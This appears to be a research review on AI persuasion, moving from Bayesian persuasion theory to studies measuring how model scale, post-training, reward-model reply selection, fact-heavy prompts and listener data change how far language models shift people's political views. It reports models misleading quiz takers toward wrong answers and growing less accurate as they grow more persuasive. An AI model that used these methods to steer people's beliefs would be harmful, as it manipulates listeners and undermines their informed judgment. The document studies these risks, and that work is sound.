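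The judge acquits everyone if he investigates nothing, and convicts only the guilty 30% if he uncovers the whole truth. He does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that is all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows that a result pointing to guilt is right half the time, which is just enough for her to convict, so she convicts all 60. She knows that the other 40 are innocent. The probability of guilt she assigns still averages 30% across all defendants, as it must, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

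No investigation can get the judge to convict in more than 60% of cases. Suppose she convicts in a share p of them. Her belief in guilt is at least 0.5 in those cases and at least 0 in the rest, so it averages at least 0.5p. That average must equal her prior belief, 0.3, so p is at most 0.3/0.5, or 60%. In general, the limit is the prior belief divided by the belief the listener needs before she will act. A judge who required 90% certainty would convict at most a third of defendants.

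The 60% limit holds for any form of communication between the prosecutor and the judge. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a persuader who cannot commit to honest reporting never does better than one who can, and may do much worse. If the prosecutor could simply assert that a defendant was guilty, he would do so every time, and the judge would learn to ignore him and never convict.

The limit still allows large changes of mind, since a genuine confession could take the judge from 30% to near certainty. It also allows deception of a kind, because 30 innocent people go to prison. But a persuader cannot, on average, move a rational listener towards a falsehood. Even under the prosecutor's best investigation, the judge's average belief in the guilt of innocent defendants falls from 30% to 21%. A more intelligent prosecutor might find the best investigation sooner, but he could not convict more than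 60% of defendants.

### How real listeners move the limit

Many people change their beliefs less than the evidence warrants. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025) considers a judge who moves only half as far as she should. She starts with a 25% belief in guilt and convicts if it reaches 50%. A prosecutor could get a rational judge with the same starting belief and threshold to convict at most half of defendants (0.25/0.50). To get this judge to 50%, he needs evidence that would take a rational judge to 75%, so with a single message he can win at most a third of his cases (0.25/0.75).

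Slowness to change one's mind lowers the limit on how much one message can persuade, but it can raise the limit for repeated messages. Suppose a listener gives a claim a 50% chance of being true, and her belief moves only half as far as it should in response to evidence. The persuader wants her average belief in the claim to be as high as possible. If she were rational, that average would stay at 50%. He first shows her conclusive proof of whether the claim is true. If it is false, her belief falls only to 25%, and he stops. If it is true, he repeats the proof until her belief is close to 100%. The two outcomes are equally likely, so her belief averages about 62.5%. Azrieli and Das found a strategy that reaches 63.5%, and they show that no strategy could exceed 75%.

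People may also mistake repetition for independent confirmation, a bias called correlation neglect, which raises the limit much further. Suppose the prosecutor has one expert report but presents it through two witnesses who seem independent. The judge's odds of guilt must rise by a factor of 7/3 to reach 50%. If she treats the two statements as separate evidence, each needs to raise the odds by a factor of only about 1.53. A report that weak can point to guilt for 65% of innocent defendants, up from 43%, so the prosecutor wins 76% of his cases, or 94% with ten witnesses.

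*Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* (Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, 2022) proves that a persuader with enough messages can lead a listener who never suspects the messages are connected to almost any belief, true or false. In one example, the listener starts undecided between two answers, and the persuader wants her at least two-thirds sure of the wrong one. He succeeds a third of the time with one message, half the time with three and two-thirds of the time with ten. This is a worst case, because real people sometimes notice when several speakers use the same script.

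The 60% limit also depends on the judge being right that 30% of defendants are guilty. If the true figure were 70% and she still believed 30%, the same investigation would convict 83% of defendants. If the true figure were 10%, it would convict 49%. Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* studies persuaders and listeners who disagree from the start. Kamenica summarises its main finding as follows. If the listener's choice depends only on her average estimate, such a disagreement nearly always gives the persuader something to gain from providing information. This can be true even when the listener's mistake already favours the persuader.

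Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge knows what each piece of evidence means, but real listeners often need help interpreting it. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies persuaders who only interpret facts the listener already has. For example, an investment manager who lost money for three years and made some in the fourth might claim that he changed his method, so only the fourth year counts. Listeners find an interpretation more compelling when it fits the facts better, but better-fitting interpretations also change their beliefs less. A persuader with several listeners does better if he can privately give each one a different interpretation.

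Aina's *Tailored Stories* considers persuaders who offer interpretations without knowing what the listener will see. A politician might tell his supporters before an election that a victory will prove his popularity and a defeat will prove fraud. Supporters who accept both explanations will think him the rightful winner whatever the result. A rational listener could not become more favourable to him in both cases, because her possible beliefs after the election must average out to the one she started with.

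A persuader might also change what the listener wants. If the prosecutor made the judge care less about convicting innocent people, so that she would convict at 40% certainty of guilt, he could win 75% of his cases without better evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow rule this out by assuming her preferences are fixed.

Other departures work against the persuader. According to Kamenica, a listener who can check the facts for herself never helps him and may harm him. He also has to know his listener. The prosecutor's best investigation leaves the judge exactly 50% sure of guilt, so a judge who needed 60% would never convict on it. If he knew her threshold, he could strengthen the evidence and win half his cases. Robertson similarly finds that a prosecutor cannot persuade a judge at all if he underestimates her loss aversion, the extent to which losses weigh more heavily with her than equal gains.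 Small lapses in the judge's choices matter much less. *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (2023) shows that a prosecutor who allows for them can do almost as well as he would without them.

Even if a capable AI cannot raise the limit on persuasion, it could get closer to that limit than most people do, because it might judge more accurately what each listener believes and how much evidence she needs.

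### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

If the best human persuaders are already nearly as good as anyone could be, no AI, however capable, would persuade much better. People disagree strongly about this, partly because they mean different things by "superhuman persuasion". Some include blackmail, bribery and drugs, while others mean only talking. Some sceptics also imagine a system that could convince anyone of anything, which is a far higher standard than beating the best human.

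Sceptics argue that history offers no clear examples of extraordinary persuaders. Famous politicians rose to power once or twice, usually in circumstances that suited them, and nobody has done it repeatedly in very different countries. Hypnosis works mainly on people who want it to. Sales staff are trained, but sceptics say that beyond a modest level of skill, success depends mostly on finding the right customers and making many attempts. Luck can also be mistaken for talent. If 1,024 equally skilled politicians each fought ten contests with even odds, we would expect one of them to win all ten.

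Those who think people can be extremely persuasive cite examples such as Lyndon Johnson, whose biographers describe an exceptional ability to win over other politicians. Lenin wrote about how to take power years before he had the chance, so his rise was not luck alone. These cases are suggestive, but historians choose whom to write about after seeing who succeeded.

The sceptics' other main argument is that listeners are hard to persuade. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much less gullible than we tend to think. McKenna draws on his work to explain why propaganda and advertising usually have little effect on attitudes. People look for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy or does not have their interests at heart, a habit that Mercier and others call epistemic vigilance. McKenna concludes that it is far from obvious that AI will ever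 persuade significantly better than people, because there may be limits on how persuadable humans are. Societies also respond to new methods of influence, for example by passing laws or publicising how the methods work.

This is good evidence against easy mass persuasion but weaker evidence about individual conversations, because an advertisement gives everyone the same message and cannot answer objections. Vigilance may also depend on signs that used to be reliable. A long, thoughtful reply from a stranger suggests that he took trouble over it, but a language model can produce one with almost no human effort. People might learn to discount this sign, as they learned to discount mass mailings that address them by name, but that may take a while.

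A more ambitious reply is that one system could combine the strengths of many human persuaders. Suppose 20 skilled speakers can each win over 5% of the public on some question. If each speaker's successes are independent of the others', at least one of them would win over about 64% of people (1 − 0.95²⁰). A system that could use all 20 styles and match the style to the listener would then be far more persuasive than any one speaker. But if the same easily led 5% agree with every speaker, combining the styles gains nothing. The system would also have to choose the right style early, because people may stop listening after a few failed attempts.

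Even if there is a ceiling, it may not matter much. If a campaign moves one voter in a hundred from its opponent to itself, the margin changes by two points, which is enough to decide a close election. A slight advantage would therefore be valuable, even if persuasion had little room for improvement. If both campaigns used equally good systems, much of the advantage would cancel out.

Experiments could settle more of this than history can. Researchers could repeatedly assign the same persuaders to random listeners and topics. If extraordinary persuaders exist, the same few people should do far better than the rest each time. If the sceptics are right, the rankings should change considerably between trials, and the best persuaders should be only slightly better than average. Researchers could also record which kinds of people each speaker persuades. If different speakers reliably persuaded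 different kinds of people, the argument from combined strengths would look much stronger.

If the ceiling on persuasion is low, the effects of AI persuaders should level off near those of the best human persuaders, even as the systems become more capable, learn more about their listeners and get more time with them. Effects that kept growing well past that level would be evidence against a low ceiling, especially if they lasted for months in people who expected an attempt at persuasion and had also heard the other side. Levelling off would be harder to interpret if all the systems had similar training, because their design might then be the cause, and a better persuader might still have larger effects.

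## Whether persuasiveness comes from scale or from training

A developer who wants a more persuasive language model can make it larger, change its post-training or give it different instructions. Larger models tend to be more capable, so if persuasiveness comes with general capability, it should grow with scale regardless of post-training. If it depends mostly on post-training and instructions, two models of the same scale could differ greatly in how persuasive they are.

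### A single written message

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, tested the simplest case, in which someone reads one short argument and cannot reply. In spring 2024 they had 24 models write arguments of about 200 words for ten American policies, such as abolishing the electoral college. They randomly assigned 25,982 American adults to read a model's message, a human's message or nothing, and then asked them how much they agreed with the policy.

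Two of the models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were leading commercial systems at the time. The other 22 were open models with 70 million to 72 billion weights. Hackenburg and colleagues gave all 22 the same post-training, on 10,000 general examples of following instructions, so that differences in post-training would not obscure the effect of size.

A message from a model of average size moved readers 5.8 percentage points towards its side. Larger models did better, and the gain from increasing the number of weights from N₁ to N₂ was roughly

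1.26 × ln(N₂/N₁) points.

A tenfold increase in weights therefore added about 2.9 points. Going from 7 billion to 70 billion weights adds 63 billion, but gaining another 2.9 points would take 630 billion more. These are the diminishing returns in the paper's title.

The returns may diminish even faster than the formula implies. A curve that flattens towards a ceiling fitted the data somewhat better, and it predicts that a model with 30 trillion weights would beat one with 300 billion by only 1.25 points. Another curve, which fitted slightly worse, predicts a gain of up to 5 points. The researchers could not firmly rule out the larger gain because nobody had built models that large to test.

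They also examined why larger models did better. They gave each message one point for readable English, one for keeping to the topic and one for arguing the assigned side. Models that averaged 2 or less did not persuade anyone, and persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. After the researchers adjusted for this score, size no longer predicted persuasiveness. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already scored the maximum of 3, so they could not become more persuasive by raising their scores. The analysis was exploratory, and the score may stand in for some other quality that improves with size. But it suggests that scale helped mostly by making models able to do the task.

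Once a model could do the task, the particular message mattered more than which model wrote it. After adjusting for model size, the standard deviation of effects was 3.4 points between messages and about 1 point between models.

General post-training also made little difference here. In a pilot study, the researchers trained one 7-billion-weight model separately on three public sets of instructions and compared the results with the version that Meta, its maker, had trained at much greater expense. The four versions did not differ significantly in persuasiveness. However, none of this training was meant to make the model persuasive, and a model has no chance to answer objections when it sends only one message.

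### Separating scale from post-training in conversation

Some of the same researchers then tested conversations. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) covered 19 models and 707 political issues. It used 76,977 responses from adults in the United Kingdom, some of whom had more than one conversation.

Each person rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked with a model that argued for an assigned side, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could collect their fee after two turns but stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes.

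Commercial models differ in both scale and post-training, and their makers disclose little about either. Hackenburg and colleagues gave a range of open models identical post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations, which left scale as the main difference. To isolate the effect of post-training, they compared models of the same scale that had been post-trained differently.

Scale here means the amount of computation used in pre-training. Among the open models with identical post-training, ten times as much computation added 1.83 points to the persuasive effect, with a 95% interval of 1.42 to 2.25. Across all 17 models in the analysis of scale, the same increase added 1.59 points. Among commercial models, each with its developer's own post-training, the estimate was only 0.32 points, with an interval of −1.18 to 1.85.

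The clearest example of the effect of post-training is GPT-4o. OpenAI released one version in August 2024 and another in March 2025, apparently at the same scale. The older version moved people 8.6 points and the newer one 11.8, and in a direct comparison the newer one was ahead by 3.5 points. At 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in computation, a 3.5-point gain from scale alone would take about 160 times as much computation. xAI's Grok 3 used roughly 12 times as much computation as GPT-4o, according to outside estimates, but moved people only 9.1 points.

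OpenAI has not explained exactly how the two versions differ, so the researchers inferred that post-training was the cause. This is plausible because companies update models this way much more often than they repeat pre-training. But OpenAI could have changed other things too.

Conversation also persuaded people more than a written message did. A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved readers 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 3.6 points more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages in its American experiments, so the benefit of conversation may depend on how researchers set it up. In the British study, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later.

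### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two ways of training models specifically to persuade. In the first, they trained two of Meta's open Llama models, with 8 billion and 405 billion weights, to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier stage of the experiment. This added 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance.

The second method worked much better. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations as a reward model, to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the Llama model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.32 points to a starting effect of 7.3.

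As a simplification, suppose the true persuasiveness of a model's possible replies follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the predictions have a correlation of ρ with it. Choosing the reply with the highest prediction out of 12 then gains about 1.63ρσ on average, and choosing from 20 gains about 1.87ρσ. Eight more candidates therefore add little, but the gain rises in direct proportion to the predictor's accuracy (ρ) and the variety of the replies (σ). The researchers suggest that low variety is why the method added only 0.63 points on average to commercial models, whose post-training tends to make their replies more alike.

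Hackenburg and colleagues report that this method raised the small Llama model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o or slightly ahead. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg concludes that people can fine-tune very small, widely available models to be as persuasive as massive proprietary ones. But the complete system was not small, because the reward model that chose the small model's replies was a version of GPT-4o. Fine-tuning the Llama models on persuasive conversations, without a reward model, had added almost nothing to their persuasiveness.

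### Instructions, and knowing the listener

The researchers also gave each model one of eight instructions. The most basic, which told it only to be as persuasive as it could, produced an effect of 8.3 points. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6, an increase of 27%. Some techniques well regarded in political psychology did worse than the basic instruction. These included moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which a persuader listens without judgement and exchanges personal stories.

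Giving models information about the listener made them only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave some models the person's initial rating and reasons, and trained others on data that also included details such as age and party. On average this added 0.43 points, and no version added more than 1. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) had earlier found that messages GPT-4 tailored to each reader were no more persuasive overall than untailored ones.

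These results count against the idea that a capable AI would persuade mainly by understanding each person unusually well. But a model also learns about its listener during the conversation, because she tells it what she thinks. The 0.43 points measure only the gain from giving the model information in advance, and a few demographic facts are much less than a close friend would know.

The table compares the changes that the study tested. The first two rows are predictions for models larger than any it included.

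| Change | Gain (points) | Starting effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the computation of the leading models | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| 100 times the computation of the leading models | 3.19 | 10.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | 3.50 | 8.6 |
| Reward model, Llama models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations, Llama models | 0.26 (not significant) | 7.3 |
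| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Information about the listener | 0.43 | 8.5 |

The paper's headline figure for post-training, a 51% increase in persuasiveness, is the largest gain measured. Most combinations of model and method gained much less.

### More claims, and less accurate ones

Many of the successful changes led models to make more factual claims. The researchers counted every claim that could be fact-checked, whether or not it was true. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with an extra 0.30 points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions in the study, and 75% among commercial models.

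The researchers did not vary the number of claims on its own, so something else may explain part of this relationship. For example, an instruction to use evidence might also make a model sound more confident. Still, the relationship appeared whether the extra claims came from an instruction or from training.

The additional claims were less reliable. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, rated 81% of the study's 466,769 claims as accurate. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time when it was told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Its accuracy was also 12.5 percentage points lower than that of the older, less persuasive version. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 points, while training them to imitate persuasive conversations raised it by 4.9 points without making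 them more persuasive.

The evidence suggests that the models did not become more persuasive by making more false claims. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false ones did not persuade better. The falsehoods therefore look like a by-product of saying more. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to use information, and fewer than 10 otherwise. At the accuracy rates above, its listeners heard about twice as many true claims with the instruction as without it, and more than four times as many false ones.

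The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instruction, training and information about the listener. The average effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for a typical condition, and about 26 points among people who initially disagreed. These conversations averaged 22.5 claims instead of 5.6. At 0.30 points each, the 17 extra claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 extra points. Inaccurate claims rose from about one per conversation to about seven.

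Accuracy depended on scale and post-training much as persuasion did. Larger models were more accurate when post-training was identical, but among commercial models, post-training could cancel this advantage. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, 13 percentage points more than for GPT-3.5, a much smaller model released over two years earlier.

### Why scale still matters

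The largest open model in the analysis of scale used about 5,000 times as much computation as the smallest. At 1.83 points for each tenfold increase, this is worth about 6.8 points, nearly twice the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o. The comparison with post-training concerns the next step beyond the leading models of 2025. It is a poor guide to how those models became persuasive, and it does not show that scale has little to do with persuasion.

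Post-training also needs a capable model to work on. A reward model that picks the best of 12 replies is little help if all 12 are incoherent, as the smallest models' messages sometimes were in the earlier experiment. Scale may help indirectly, since the predictor that improved the small Llama model was a version of a much larger model.

Scale may still make commercial models more persuasive, despite the weak result for them. The interval of −1.18 to 1.85 includes zero, but it also includes the overall estimate of 1.59 points. Each of these models had different post-training, which may have hidden any effect of scale. A company that doubled its computation and kept the best available post-training would probably still get a slightly more persuasive model.

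The assumption is also about general capability, which is different from scale. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 may have come from post-training and reasoning, as Mowshowitz argued. If so, the newer GPT-4o might have been more persuasive because its post-training made it more capable in general. The gap between the two versions therefore shows that persuasiveness can change a great deal at a fixed scale, but not that it can change at a fixed level of general capability.

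The reward model comes much closer to a proper test. It leaves the weights of the underlying Llama model unchanged, so that model is no better at mathematics or programming than before, but the whole system persuades better because it has a component built for that purpose. Similarly, telling a model in its prompt to use facts does not make it more intelligent. Each change added a little over 2 points without improving the model in general, so design could account for a good part of the difference in persuasiveness between current systems.

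### Four leading models compared

If general capability were the main influence on persuasion, the most capable models should also be the most persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) provide a rough check of this in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They ran two experiments with 19,145 Americans in total, on raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and on letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents.

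An effect of 0.187 means that the share of people who ended up on the side the model promoted was 18.7 percentage points higher than in the control group. The measure does not capture small changes such as moving from strong to mild disagreement, so these figures are not comparable with the British ones.

In the first experiment, every model had a larger effect than a campaign video. On immigration, the models' effect averaged 0.203, compared with 0.135 for the video. But the video lasted only 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical conversation included 614 words from the model, so the models' advantage may come largely from the extra time and words.

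The second experiment, in late 2025, tested four recent models. Each argued against the view the person had stated beforehand. Half the conversations used a plain instruction to persuade, and the other half used the fact-focused instruction that had worked best in the British study.

| Model | Overall effect | Plain instruction | Instruction to use information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.187 | 0.174 | 0.203 |
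| GPT-5 | 0.156 | 0.204 | 0.110 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.147 | 0.159 | 0.136 |
| Grok 4 | 0.118 | 0.104 | 0.137 |

One sentence in the prompt changed how the four models ranked. GPT-5 was the most persuasive with the plain instruction and the least persuasive with the instruction to use information. Some of this could be chance, but GPT-4.1 had also become less persuasive with the same instruction in the first experiment, where its effect fell from 0.171 to 0.127. Claude and Grok became more persuasive with the instruction in both experiments.

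When Chen and colleagues had a model rate the conversations, citing sources and numbers had no detectable association with how much people changed their views. This conflicts with the British finding that information was the most effective approach. Urging people to act, such as by calling a representative, had the strongest association, but models may have urged action when people were already changing their minds. The two studies also covered different models, countries and issues. Even so, the effect of information appears to depend on the model, so the British finding is not yet a general law of AI persuasion.

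The overall order is less certain than it looks in the table. The standard errors, which measure the typical size of chance variation, are 0.051 for Claude, 0.029 for GPT-5, 0.042 for Gemini and 0.030 for Grok. The gap of 0.069 between Claude and Grok is only slightly larger than its uncertainty. But much of that uncertainty comes from differences in effect between issues and sides, and all four models were tested on the same issues and sides. On the minimum wage alone, Claude scored 0.167 and Grok 0.107, each with a standard error of 0.014, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large. GPT-5 and Gemini were too close to rank on either issue.

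The side a model argued for mattered more than which model it was. Claude's effect was 0.262 when it argued for the two policies and 0.118 when it argued against them, and the difference was at least 0.09 for each of the other models. The models argued for the policies with people who had opposed the policies and against the policies with people who had supported them, so the difference may come from the audience as well as the arguments.

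The paper's descriptions of the four models suggest that this order differs from their order in general capability, though scores for all four on an index such as Epoch AI's would allow a better comparison. Chen and colleagues note that Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most persuasive of the four, had a reputation as the best model for coding and operating computers. Analysts at the investment firm Bridgewater credited Gemini 3, which came third, with the largest jump in general performance since OpenAI's o3.

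Four models are too few to show much, even with exact scores. They can be ranked in 24 different orders, so two unrelated rankings would match perfectly about 4% of the time, and would either match perfectly or differ only by swapping two neighbours about 17% of the time. Errors in both measurements weaken the comparison further. The experiment can rule out a large difference in persuasiveness that perfectly follows the index, but not a moderate overall relationship between persuasiveness and the index.

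Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their experiments cannot separate this cause from post-training, which also changed with each new model. Both experiments included Grok 4, so it can serve as a rough baseline. On the minimum wage, the other three companies' newer models all did better relative to Grok 4 than their predecessors had in the first experiment, by 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points. This is consistent with newer models being more persuasive, but changes of that size could be due to chance, and the first experiment tested only one side of the issue.

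### Fine-tuning a small model

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tested whether training could make a small model more persuasive without a larger one to choose its replies. They fine-tuned a specially prepared version of Llama with 8 billion weights on examples of persuasive arguments. They then gave it preference training, which shows a model pairs of arguments and teaches it to favour the one that had persuaded people more. The 835 American participants each read texts on ten issues and rated their agreement before and after each one.

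Fine-tuning the model on persuasive arguments increased its effect on people's attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations, or 73%. Preference training added 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Texts by GPT-4, a much larger model, moved people's attitudes no further than neutral texts did.

If these results are right, a small model with the right training can out-persuade a far more capable one without it. But each group had only about 165 people, so the estimates are imprecise. A rough 95% interval for the gain from fine-tuning runs from 0.09 to 0.51 standard deviations. For preference training, a true gain of 0.2 is compatible with the data.

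The result for GPT-4 is particularly doubtful. GPT-4 Turbo's messages were among the most persuasive in the much larger experiment on single messages. Dalmiere and colleagues also ran a supplementary analysis that adjusts for people's starting attitudes, and in it GPT-4's texts were actually more persuasive than the neutral ones. They did not register their plan in advance, which makes it harder to rule out that they chose their analysis after seeing the data.

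Fine-tuning worked here but did almost nothing for the Llama models in the British study. One possible reason is that the British researchers started with models they had already trained for ordinary conversation, which could argue reasonably well. Dalmiere and colleagues' prepared model may have had more room to improve, and part of its gain could have come from recovering ability that the preparation had damaged. The training examples and the format also differed, since one team used conversations and the other used written arguments.

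Neither team checked whether persuasion training changed the models' scores on general tests. A future experiment could easily do this by running standard benchmarks before and after the training. If persuasiveness rose by a third while the benchmark scores stayed the same, that would be strong evidence that a model can become more persuasive without becoming more capable in general.

### Evidence from older models

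*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared models with human persuaders. On average, the models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09, so neither side had a detectable advantage. The results varied between studies far more than chance would explain.

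These studies used models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which differ enormously in general capability, but Hölbling and colleagues found no significant difference between the GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude groups. If capability were the main influence, the later models should have done much better against people than the earlier ones. When the analysis also accounted for the topic and whether people could reply, the GPT-3 models did better than the GPT-4 models, and interactive conversations did much better than single messages.

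That reversal is unreliable. The combined analysis estimated six quantities from only twelve results, so its formula may reflect quirks of particular studies. Most of the GPT-3 studies also used single messages, while all the Claude studies used conversations, which makes the effects of model and format hard to separate. The human standard varied too, since some studies used professional material and others used amateurs.

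### When the listener is another AI

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have one language model try to persuade another. OpenAI has tested its models with a game in which one model tries to talk another into handing over money. Such tests can run thousands of times overnight, and researchers can repeat them exactly because every persuader can face an identical listener.

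Tests on simulated listeners are weaker evidence about people, however. A model that says it has changed its mind may have no lasting opinion to change, and it may agree because its post-training rewarded agreeable answers. The persuader and the listener may also have learned what a convincing argument looks like from much the same text, in which case the persuader would do well by writing what other models rate highly, even if people found it dull. A simulated listener also does not get bored and leave, or discuss the argument with other people later. For reasons like these, Hackenburg and colleagues argue that only changes in real people's attitudes can reliably measure persuasiveness.

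An AI judge can be wrong about what persuades people, as in one experiment from their later study. For three commercial models, the reward model picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 candidates at each turn. Among the people who read these replies, the average gain in persuasion was −0.08 points.

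## AI against skilled human persuaders, and what speed contributes

Ranking models against each other cannot show whether any of them persuades better than a person. Hölbling and colleagues' meta-analysis found no clear winner between AI and humans, but it mixed strong and weak human persuaders. A fair comparison needs the same task and the same kind of listener for both sides, and human persuaders who have a reason to try hard.

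### Ordinary people as opponents

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people hold ten-minute debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side against a randomly assigned opponent, either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents received six facts about the person they were debating: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

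GPT-4 did best when it had these personal facts, raising the odds of stronger agreement with its side by 81% compared with a human opponent who lacked them. If 25% of people would reach a given level of agreement after debating a person, an 81% increase in the odds would raise that to about 38%. Without the facts, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22%, which could easily be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues first reported that the facts made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive, but after their *Author Correction* (2026) fixed a calculation error, the difference was no longer significant (P = 0.07). So GPT-4 with personal facts beat untrained people, but the facts may not have been the reason.

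GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human debaters even though it wrote fewer words, because the researchers had told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage. Its lead therefore cannot have come from writing more. However, the human standard was low, since people who debated another person tended to finish more convinced of the side they had been arguing.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, and paid them more for correct answers. A persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chatted with the quiz taker about each question and argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time. Human persuaders earned more when the quiz taker chose the assigned answer.

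Quiz takers chose the assigned answer 67.5% of the time when Claude argued for it and 59.9% of the time when a human did. Claude's lead was 3.5 percentage points when the assigned answer was right and 10.3 points when it was wrong. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant overall lead over the same human persuaders, but like Claude, it misled quiz takers more often than the humans did.

Claude's lead began at about 13 points and fell by roughly one point per question during the quiz. Quiz takers who had confidently rejected a wrong answer from Claude followed Claude 60.5% of the time afterwards, down from 72.6%. Rejecting a human persuader's wrong answer made almost no difference to how often they followed that person later. A short test can therefore overstate how well a model would persuade the same listener over a longer period.

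Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders wrote 14, so the amount of text might explain its lead, but Liu and colleagues' analysis of this was inconclusive. They found a clearer link with Claude's use of extreme words such as "completely", although these may only reflect some other feature of its writing.

### Tournament winners, debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with much more skilled human persuaders. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. Three measured attitudes and the fourth measured donations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, supported the work.

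In the attitude experiments, each listener answered three questions about one of ten British policy positions before and after a text conversation. The researchers averaged each set of answers into a score from 0 to 100. A program randomly assigned listeners to discuss the position with an AI system, discuss it with a live human persuader, or, as a control, chat with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Nobody told the listeners whether their partner was human. The median conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes.

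The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All were told to rely on information, the approach that worked best in Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' 2025 study of what makes models persuasive.

| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people | Recruited from an online research panel | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | Won a four-round online persuasion contest | 5.6 |
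| Elite debaters | Had competed at world championships; researched the issues and practised for about 1.5 hours | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers; had the issues a week ahead | 5.9 |

The human persuaders had good reasons to try. The debaters chose their own issues, and the experts competed for cash bonuses of £1,000. The canvassers also earned £140 an hour. They moved listeners 6.9 points relative to the control group, but AI moved listeners almost twice as far. AI's lead over the debaters depends on the comparison. It was 6.0 points when Hackenburg and colleagues compared the debaters only with AI conversations from the same experiment.

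In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones in which they relied on facts, and AI still had a 6.0-point lead over them. This suggests that the human persuaders didn't lose just because they competed on facts, where a language model is strongest.

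The experiments also provide some of the missing evidence on whether persuasion has a ceiling. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that persuaders within the same group differed by a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points, and they could not detect any differences among the debaters. Someone two standard deviations above the average would beat it by about 1.4 points, far less than AI's lead, and no individual persuader did better than AI. This supports the sceptics' view that persuasive genius is rare or absent. But the size of AI's lead counts against their conclusion that human performance is close to the limit, at least in typed conversation.

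### Slowing the AI down

The average message from a debater had 54 words and took 95 seconds to arrive, while the average AI message had 294 words and took less than a second.

A person reading at the average speed of 238 words per minute needs 14 seconds for the debater's message and 74 seconds for the AI's. The reader therefore spends most of a conversation with a debater waiting, but most of one with an AI reading or replying. Six AI messages contain about 1,760 words, compared with about 320 in six from a debater. These AI systems could have outperformed the debaters because they made better arguments, or simply because they presented five times as much text.

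Hackenburg and colleagues first gave 43 debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at important moments. The coached debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

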